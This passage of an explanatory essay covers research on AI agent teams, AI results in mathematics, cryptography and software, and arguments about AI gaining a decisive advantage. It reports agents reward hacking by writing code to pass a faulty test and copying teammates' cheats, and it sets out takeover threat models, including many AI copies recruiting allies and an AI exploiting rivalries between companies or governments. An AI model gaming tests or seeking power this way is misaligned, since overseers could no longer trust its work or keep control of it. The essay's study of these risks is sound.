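Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Better models exceed that rate on more tasks, so the case for using a team on a given task should weaken as models improve. But the threshold is approximate. Teams still gained a little on office tasks, where single agents succeeded well over 45% of the time, and the software and command-line results are based on 20 problems each. The models are also about a year old, and no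 team had more than nine agents.

Coordination takes up a growing share of the token budget as teams grow. In the same experiments, a single agent took about 7 turns per task and a team with a coordinator took about 28, so the team had far fewer tokens for each turn. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent fell until teams had about eight agents, and then rose.

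### Teams against one agent with the same budget

In theory, a single agent that reads everything and makes perfect use of it will do at least as well as one that relies on its teammates' summaries. This is because a summary of a document can't contain more information about the answer than the document itself.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. Each had the same limit on "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent was right 41.8% of the time on average and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap nearly closed, with scores of 42.6% and 42.3%.

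Teams did better when the limit was too low for useful reasoning. One kind of team also did better when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random words, perhaps because working in separate steps helped the agents ignore the nonsense. Real agents also make imperfect use of what they read, so a team could have an advantage on a long and confusing set of documents. The experiment covered only questions with short answers, not long projects that use tools.

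If the budget isn't fixed, a team of agents may do better because it uses more computing. Anthropic described its multi-agent research system in June 2025 and, according to Tran and Kiela, attributed much of the apparent advantage of such systems to extra computing. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 15 times as many tokens. A customer who needs the best possible answer may be happy to pay for the extra computing, but the gain does not show that dividing the work was better than giving one agent the same budget or running it many times.

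*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which a model answering alone was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the five copies' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate looked useful compared with a single answer because it included five attempts, but the discussion itself made the result worse.

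Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same problem in other studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single quick attempt by one model, but in 53 of these the team's lead disappeared when the model was allowed repeated attempts. Many of the 53 leads were small enough to be due to chance. The comparisons come from a hand-picked set of mostly sceptical studies, so they can't show how often teams fail in general.

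Discussion can do harm by making agents agree on a mistake. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of a small model answered multiple-choice questions. All five agreed on a wrong answer 2.4% of the time when they answered separately and 16.4% of the time after a debate.

According to *PACE*, communication can help when agents have different information, have access to an outside checker, or are different models that make different mistakes. Human professions usually meet the first and third conditions, because their members have different training, clients and experience. A thousand copies of one model that have read the same material meet neither. Experiments with copies therefore give little reason to think that a thousand different people would be equally wasteful.

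### Larger groups of agents

Agents with different information don't always share it well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favored the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

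Giving all the facts to one agent worked best here. That is easy when the facts are written down, but not when they are tacit knowledge spread across a profession.

Anthropic also compared coordinated and independent agents on finding security flaws in software, a task many agents can work on at once. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could search wherever they liked. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each with its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

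The coordinated agents found about three times as many flaws per token. But about half of those flaws were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number per token. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so freedom to choose where to look seems to have mattered more than help from other agents. Forty-five coordinated agents running Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, found 41 flaws. Unless the two runs differed greatly in length, model quality mattered more than coordination.

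One agent's mistake in a large program can ruin another's work, whereas a missed flaw doesn't make anyone else's search harder. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game together, and all the games were bad. With two older models, the share of proposed changes accepted into the game fell steeply as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Agents running most newer models avoided this by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on shared files and still had a high share of their changes accepted.

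The copies also made very similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate version of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. Repeatedly resubmitting a job helps a single agent get ahead of the others, but it fails when every copy does it.

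### An AI researcher against human experts

Most of these experiments compare AI systems with each other. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with people at designing experiments in AI research. Each human or AI researcher worked on one problem, such as choosing data to train a language model, and decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. Each had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

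A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, built and ran every experiment, so the researchers wrote no code. The agent had no information about whether a person or a model had requested each experiment. Using the same agent kept coding skill the same for everyone. Otherwise, a model that wrote code quickly could have beaten a person who chose better experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each expert and model needed to reach the same result. If the best expert takes 40 hours on the chip and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That average covers seven of the eight tasks, because Opus 5.5 refused to do the other one. Models' results on individual tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more. The 24 experts were spread across the tasks, with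 at least two on each, so the model was compared with the best of a few people on each task, not the best of 24.

The efficiency figure describes time on one chip and can't be converted into a number of workers. A larger group of experts with more chips could run more experiments at once, but would still have to wait for one round of results before planning the next. Better judgment reduces the number of rounds, so it is especially valuable where experiments are the bottleneck, and harder to replace with extra people.

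The model was also much cheaper, with an average cost of $282 per run for Opus 5.5 compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. For the price of one expert, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. Each task came with a score that researchers could check as they worked, so the best result would be fairly easy to recognise. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this, but they expect that agents would do better with the same budget as the experts.

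Real research often has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two other models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

TasteVal also leaves out deciding what problem to work on, which is an important part of research. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72% of them combined existing methods without changing them much. The result is good evidence that one model can use known methods better than a few experts can, but it is little evidence about discoveries that require a new method.

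### Mistakes that spread

Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to the whole group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

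Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

The formula for repeated attempts applies to failures as well as successes. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If nearly all the others then copy that agent, cheating becomes common across the group even though each agent would rarely cheat on its own.

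The cheat spread even when a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and the shared record labeled nearly every cheat "rejected". Still, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in that record. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, but also that any cheat shows them a method. The second explanation fits these results better, because correct code could not pass the faulty test and the cheat showed the agents code that could.

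Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six others. One agent in each network had instructions to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem, in which false proofs spread among agents through a shared library.

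Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so agents that share a model can also share good behaviour. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such failures start in ordinary work.

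Copies would also use a shared record to pass on useful discoveries, so cutting agents off from each other's work would make this harder. A developer could delete rejected work instead of labelling it, but the agents would lose their record of what had already failed.

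## What AI systems have done at work

In experiments, agents work on tasks that researchers have chosen and can score. AI systems have also produced results in mathematics, cryptography and software that people wanted for their own sake. The most impressive results come from work that a computer can check. Gains have so far been smaller and harder to measure in jobs that also depend on other people's decisions or on equipment.

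### Hundreds of open problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research problems and gave anyone with an AI system a week to solve them. The results suggested that AI was not about to replace mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Eight months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All the manuscripts came from a model the company had not released.

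The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

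The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each complete solution. Even $17,000 would pay a mathematician for only a few months.

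The total depended on both the agent's skill and the number of copies. One agent spending three hours on each of 4,000 problems would need 500 days, whereas 4,000 copies could finish in an afternoon. But the copies did not need to work together on most problems, so a single agent was usually skilled enough to find something that the whole profession had not found.

That comparison is unfair to mathematicians on some open problems, because few people have tried to solve them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that Paul Erdős alone posed thousands of questions, which is too many for mathematicians to spend years on each. An AI system that tries every problem on a long list will solve some that a good specialist could have solved in a month.

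Earlier neglect of a problem does not explain the best results. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at each edge of the strip. The model proved in 199 pages that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Leech and colleagues cite the number theorist Calegari's view that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

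This result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. The hardest problems may still need a lot of it, as well as a very capable model.

### What a computer can check

Mathematics suits AI partly because a program can check a proof. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the October manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on its construction. None of the three had Lean code.

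In a long chain of results, as in Kremer's chains of tasks, one error can undermine the final result. The model also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three proofs had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86%. Checking every step by computer removes most of this risk, so later proofs can safely build on earlier ones.

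But a computer cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one people wanted. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the code mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a very short proof of a worthless statement. Xena therefore recommends extra tests for code written by AI, and wrote in mid-November that mathematicians had not yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

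How long such checks take depends on the subject. The formal statement of the result about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a specialist can read it quickly. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists took much more work to check, because the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, has far more complicated definitions.

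Five outside experts reviewed the Yang–Mills proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. On 3 November they were still comparing the proof's definitions with those that physicists use, and they finished by 25 November. A computer could check whether the proof was valid, but establishing what it proved took weeks of work by a few experts, who are scarce in this field.

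A faster model would not shorten that step unless people also trusted AI to do it. The supply of experts could even shrink. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports concern that the upheaval will affect graduate students most, and they would otherwise learn to do these checks.

### A broken code and a translated program

Finding a weakness in a cryptographic scheme is another task where the best attempt counts. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review by July 2026, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with one researcher guiding the model. PostQuantum.com reported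 that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

An attacker needed only one weakness in HAWK, so its designers had to make every part secure. In a field like this, one very capable system can therefore undo the work of many careful people, even if it could not have designed a better code. The model probably outdid less human effort than the two years of review suggest, because cryptographers also had other candidates to examine and other jobs to do.

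It is hard to judge from outside how much the researcher contributed. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes one of the prompts to the model, which included the words "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Writing encouragement like this requires no new cryptographic ideas, but deciding which code to attack and when to keep going may have mattered a lot.

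Software offers a clearer case of one person directing work that would usually need a team. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude translated the roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or even read closely.

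Sumner, the supervisor, knew Bun unusually well because he created it. He also worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. An average engineer at an ordinary firm might have needed longer to notice what had gone wrong.

### The human work underneath

All of these systems started from work people had already done. For Bun, the old program showed exactly what the new one should do. HAWK's designers had published their code and the reasoning behind it. The mathematical model had learned from centuries of human proofs.

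Some of the model's solutions draw on specific earlier work. The mathematician Roman Sauer often uses a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding that trick, along with two papers based on it, in the model's solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The stated contribution of the proof about the zeta function is similar, in that it makes two existing methods of comparison compatible.

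Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills manuscript did not properly credit the earlier research its construction is based on. Mathematicians had already accused the company of breaking academic norms in results it published in August, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. When a paper omits its sources, readers are likely to overestimate how much of the result came from the model.

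Earlier work made these solutions possible, but it doesn't explain why nobody had found them, since the mathematicians who had failed to solve the problems could read the same papers. One likely reason is the burden of knowledge: there is too much for any one person to learn. Sauer knew the trick but may not have known the two problems, and specialists in those problems may never have heard of the trick. A system that knows both can apply the trick to the problems without the two groups having to meet.

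Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes even the most impressive AI results in mathematics up to that point as applications of known techniques, and developing entirely new theory as the next significant step. If AI systems could only combine old ideas, their progress would eventually slow unless people kept supplying new ones. The October release gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would run out of ideas soon, because the model's results have begun to build on each other. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the zeta function.

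### Successes without a count of failures

Companies choose which achievements to announce. If a hundred firms tried to translate a large program in two weeks and five succeeded, the public might read five enthusiastic reports and none about the other 95. The same reports would appear if only five firms had tried and all had succeeded. A case like Bun therefore shows that such a job is possible, but not how often attempts succeed.

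In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by its model Astra to ten mathematics problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people also turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with its help. The full cost therefore includes their work as well as the computing.

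The October release was better because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. The success rate was about 9% if partial progress counts. Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The October rate still depends on the choice of problems, since a list with more easy ones would raise it without any improvement in the model. Epoch AI has therefore assembled a fixed set of open problems so that successes can be compared with a known total.

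The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also objects that OpenAI described its procedure only vaguely. He writes in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the model could be a real step towards general intelligence, but could also be a system trained on proofs that Lean had checked, with no comparable ability elsewhere. The attack on HAWK and the translation of Bun show that AI can do more than prove theorems, but a program can test the results of both. They don't show how well AI would do at work without such a test.

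### Flaws found faster than people fix them

When AI speeds up only the part of a job that a computer can check, the rest can lag behind, as has happened with security flaws. AI can search large amounts of code cheaply, as the agents that shared a forum showed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

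Before a report of a software flaw protects anyone, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm that the flaw is real and fix it without breaking something else. Users then have to install the new version. If a project's maintainers can handle 20 reports a month, the backlog grows by 10 a month when AI finds 30 flaws and by 280 when it finds 300. The extra reports help mainly by letting maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

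The 4% figure probably understates the eventual benefit. Some reports may have been recent, and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. AI can also write the repair, so the maintainer would have less to do. But many projects will want a person to approve changes to important software, especially when attackers could disguise harmful changes as repairs.

Until a flaw is fixed, finding it can help an attacker more than a defender, because the attacker does not need the maintainer's approval or the users' cooperation. A very capable system could therefore be much stronger at attack than at defence for a while, even if it were equally good at finding flaws for both.

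### AI research at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An AI company should be one of the easiest places for AI to speed up work, because its staff understand the models and much of their output is code. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

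Writing most of the code need not make the whole process much faster. If a fraction s of the time goes on tasks that AI makes g times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1/[(1 − s) + s/g]

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to improve a model, then doing it instantly makes the whole process only 1.43 times as fast. At 90%, the process would become ten times as fast. The rest of the time might go on waiting for computing power, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Better decisions about experiments, which TasteVal measured, would help with some of that.

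A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview at the end of November.

The two accounts could both be true. Progress may become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so without growing help from AI, the index might have begun to level off instead of rising steadily. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered. However, the head of an AI company has an interest in presenting its products as powerful, and his statement in the interview was an opinion, while the report contained measurements. Separating AI's contribution from that of extra computing power would require comparing similar teams with and without AI,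 and no company is likely to maintain both for long.

### Whole projects and small shops

Most paid work is less clearly defined than a coding task or a proof. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations, building plans and product designs. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Common failures included unusable files and missing parts.

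That result comes from systems a year older than the ones that solved the mathematics problems. It could also have become outdated quickly, for the reason Kremer's model suggests. An agent that does each of 20 steps acceptably 83% of the time will complete about 2% of projects without a fault. If it improves to 97% on each step, it will complete 54%. A low success rate on complete projects can therefore come before a sudden rise, but doesn't guarantee one.

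An AI system that runs a shop also has to deal with customers, whose interests differ from the owner's. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and answered messages, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

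By December 2025, Anthropic had reported that newer models with better tools were mostly making a profit. That month, Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a similar system in their newsroom to give its stock away. Running the shop required very little of the intelligence that tests measure. The manager had to recognise when a friendly customer was taking advantage, and the journalists had every reason to keep looking for an argument that worked.

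An office shop and a set of old freelance projects are not typical of the economy. The shop's customers enjoyed tricking the AI that ran it, which most customers would not bother to do. The freelance test did not let agents ask the client questions or revise their work, as freelancers usually can. Both tests are still useful because they include the failures, which most accounts of AI at work leave out.

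### Company profits

In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans, who studied partial automation with Goldfarb, expects the upheaval in mathematics to reach nearly everyone who works with knowledge, and suggests this will happen over the next year or so. Company accounts have so far changed much more slowly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

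The share can stay flat while the effect grows, because a company counts once whether AI adds a thousand dollars to its profit or a billion. AI can also produce real gains that don't show up in profit. If every accounting firm uses AI to do the same work in half the time, competition may force them to cut prices. Customers would then receive most of the benefit, and the firms' profits might hardly change. The survey also relies on managers' judgments, and a manager may not know why profits rose.

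Even so, if AI were already doing the work of large numbers of employees at most companies, more than 37% of companies would probably have noticed. One explanation is that many jobs include tasks that current systems cannot do. Another is that companies need time to reorganise. The historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories took about four decades to gain much from electricity. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose strongly only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

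These explanations predict different things. If companies mainly need time, those that have reorganised around AI should already be doing much better than similar companies that have only bought access to a model. New companies should also do well, since they have no old procedures to replace. If the main obstacle is what current systems can do, reorganising should help little until better models arrive. A survey limited to whether AI has affected profits cannot distinguish between these explanations.

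Mathematical results may also take time to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to use it soon. He has no doubt that people would find practical uses if they understood the new ideas in all 372 cases. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The company plans to pay for workshops where people can study the results. Studying them will take considerably longer than the computing, which averaged three hours per result.

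## From superior skill to decisive advantage

People who expect a very capable AI system to gain a decisive advantage usually argue in four steps. First, the system far surpasses people at important kinds of mental work. Second, it uses that skill to get money, equipment or cooperation. Third, these resources make it more capable. Fourth, its lead keeps growing until it could prevail over all its rivals combined. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For example, a model that breaks a cryptographic scheme has shown exceptional skill but has not yet used it to acquire anything.

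### The case for a runaway lead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one small project could improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to pay for tools that help it build better tools. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thinks that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

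Yudkowsky thinks AI could have an effect on that scale because of what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. A better plough helps a farmer grow food, but it does little to help anyone design the next plough. An AI system that improves its own design becomes a better designer, and it can then look for improvements that the old version would have missed.

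Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. The process resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each unit of improvement makes k further units possible, one initial unit leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

The total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, but it has no limit if k is 1 or more. Two people who disagree slightly about k can therefore expect very different futures. Yudkowsky proposed that each side state its assumptions about returns and which historical observations would prove them wrong.

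One of his own observations is that human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species separated only a few million years ago. If better brains had quickly stopped being useful, that modest change should not have led to cities and spacecraft. But people also accumulate knowledge over generations, as Henrich emphasises, so the comparison with chimpanzees measures the combined benefit of better brains and culture.

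The usual term for such an advantage, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that a single project is more likely to gain one if AI improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it before the second-best project can catch up. In past technology races, the leader was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the first American satellite launched four months after Sputnik. An AI project with a similar lead would probably finish before any rival caught up if the improvement took a week, but rivals would catch up if it took ten years.

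The atomic bomb also shows that a large lead does not always result in domination. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not use it to overrule every other government. Bostrom suggests that an AI system might show less restraint, because it could be less averse to risk and would not have to win the agreement of many people with different aims. This argument assumes that the system's copies share a goal, which is far from certain.

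### The narrow range of human ability

The distance between an average person and Albert Einstein is small compared with the distance between a mouse and a person. Yudkowsky uses comparisons like this to argue that people underestimate how far above them a mind could be. All healthy human brains are similar in size and design, so studies of star scientists and programmers compare minds that are nearly alike. If a study finds that the top 1% of researchers publish ten times the average, we can't infer from it what a mind as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a chimpanzee could do.

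Even a large number of people might not be able to match such a mind. If some plans or inventions were as far beyond people as theorems are beyond chimpanzees, adding more people would not make up for the difference.

This argument weakens any reassurance from human data, but evidence for the opposite view is still missing. The argument also fits some kinds of work better than others. In chess, a computer program first won a tournament game against a person in 1967, but no program beat the world champion in a match until 30 years later. If human ability occupied only a tiny part of the scale in chess, programs should have crossed that range much faster.

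Chess also shows that other advantages can outweigh greater skill. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 800 points above another should score about 99% of the available points. That is roughly the gap between a world champion and a strong club player, and the best engines are probably about as far above the champion. Yet an engine that starts a slow game without its queen can lose to a strong player.

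If intelligence saturation is real, it would limit even a mind far beyond Einstein's. Data on humans can't show how often such a mind would get around a bottleneck in a way that people have missed.

### From ability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically almost the same as people thousands of years ago, but they can level mountains and alter the climate because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that societies can limit the power of AI systems without limiting their intelligence. For example, a bank can let a model recommend payments but require an employee to approve them.

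They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at two of the skills that would matter most for gaining power, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting results so far are consistent with this, since the best AI systems are about level with the best small teams. But even matching those teams would be valuable to a system that can make thousands of forecasts at once.

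Relying on limits to an AI system's power is risky because people have reasons to remove them. A company that requires human approval for every payment or code change gives up much of the speed it is paying for. If a rival drops the requirement and suffers no harm, the company will be under pressure to do the same. A very capable system might therefore gain a great deal of power by being useful, without tricking or defeating anyone.

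Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a different objection in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They argue that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans reach further ahead, because the world is too unpredictable. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every week. A system that measures the present a thousand times as precisely as its rivals can forecast only about ten weeks further ahead, since ten doublings multiply an error about a thousandfold. Another thousandfold improvement in precision would add about ten more weeks.

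Barak and Edelman therefore expect people who use AI for short-term tasks, such as analysing data or designing a product, to be able to compete with an AI system that pursues long-term goals. Their tools would give them most of the benefit of superior ability, and neither side would have much advantage in planning decades ahead.

But a system could gain power without a detailed long-term plan. A chess engine can take a pawn without calculating the rest of the game, because extra material is useful in nearly every position that might follow. Money, computing power and allies are useful in most futures too. Unpredictability is a good reason to doubt that a system could carry out an elaborate secret scheme over many years, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could steadily accumulate resources.

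Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI could defeat humanity even without superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with people's, he argues, they could recruit human allies, acquire equipment and increase their numbers, as a hostile country of that size could.

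This argument relies on the number of AI copies, so objections about the limits of genius don't apply to it. It does require the copies to keep a shared goal while they do different jobs for different people. The copies would also share blind spots, so an opponent who found a trick that worked on one could use it on all of them. Several hundred million AI workers give one side a decisive advantage only if the other side doesn't have as many of its own.

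### The Spanish conquests as a precedent

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses both cases to argue that a small group with a moderate advantage in technology and experience can take over a much larger society, so an AI system might not need an overwhelming advantage to do the same.

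The size of the Spanish force is misleading because most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were not Spanish. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, first fought him and then joined him. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies took part in the final siege. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few hundred Spaniards won by themselves. Pizarro also gained allies among peoples the Incas had conquered, and he arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar.

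Disease also helped the Spaniards. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, killing hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed many of its inhabitants, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. The Spaniards were much less vulnerable because many had survived the disease as children. It remains uncertain how much smallpox affected the outcome of the siege.

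Kokotajlo argues that local allies and disease do not fully explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge. Their Tlaxcalan allies far outnumbered them, and smallpox killed Tlaxcalans too. An outsider who can exploit existing rivalries can gain power without having many followers at the start. An AI system might do this by helping one company or government against another, while each side worries more about its familiar rival than about the system.

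The famous conquests are also a selected sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four are known to have survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. If we counted every expedition that had better weapons than the people it met, the success rate would be much lower than Mexico and Peru suggest.

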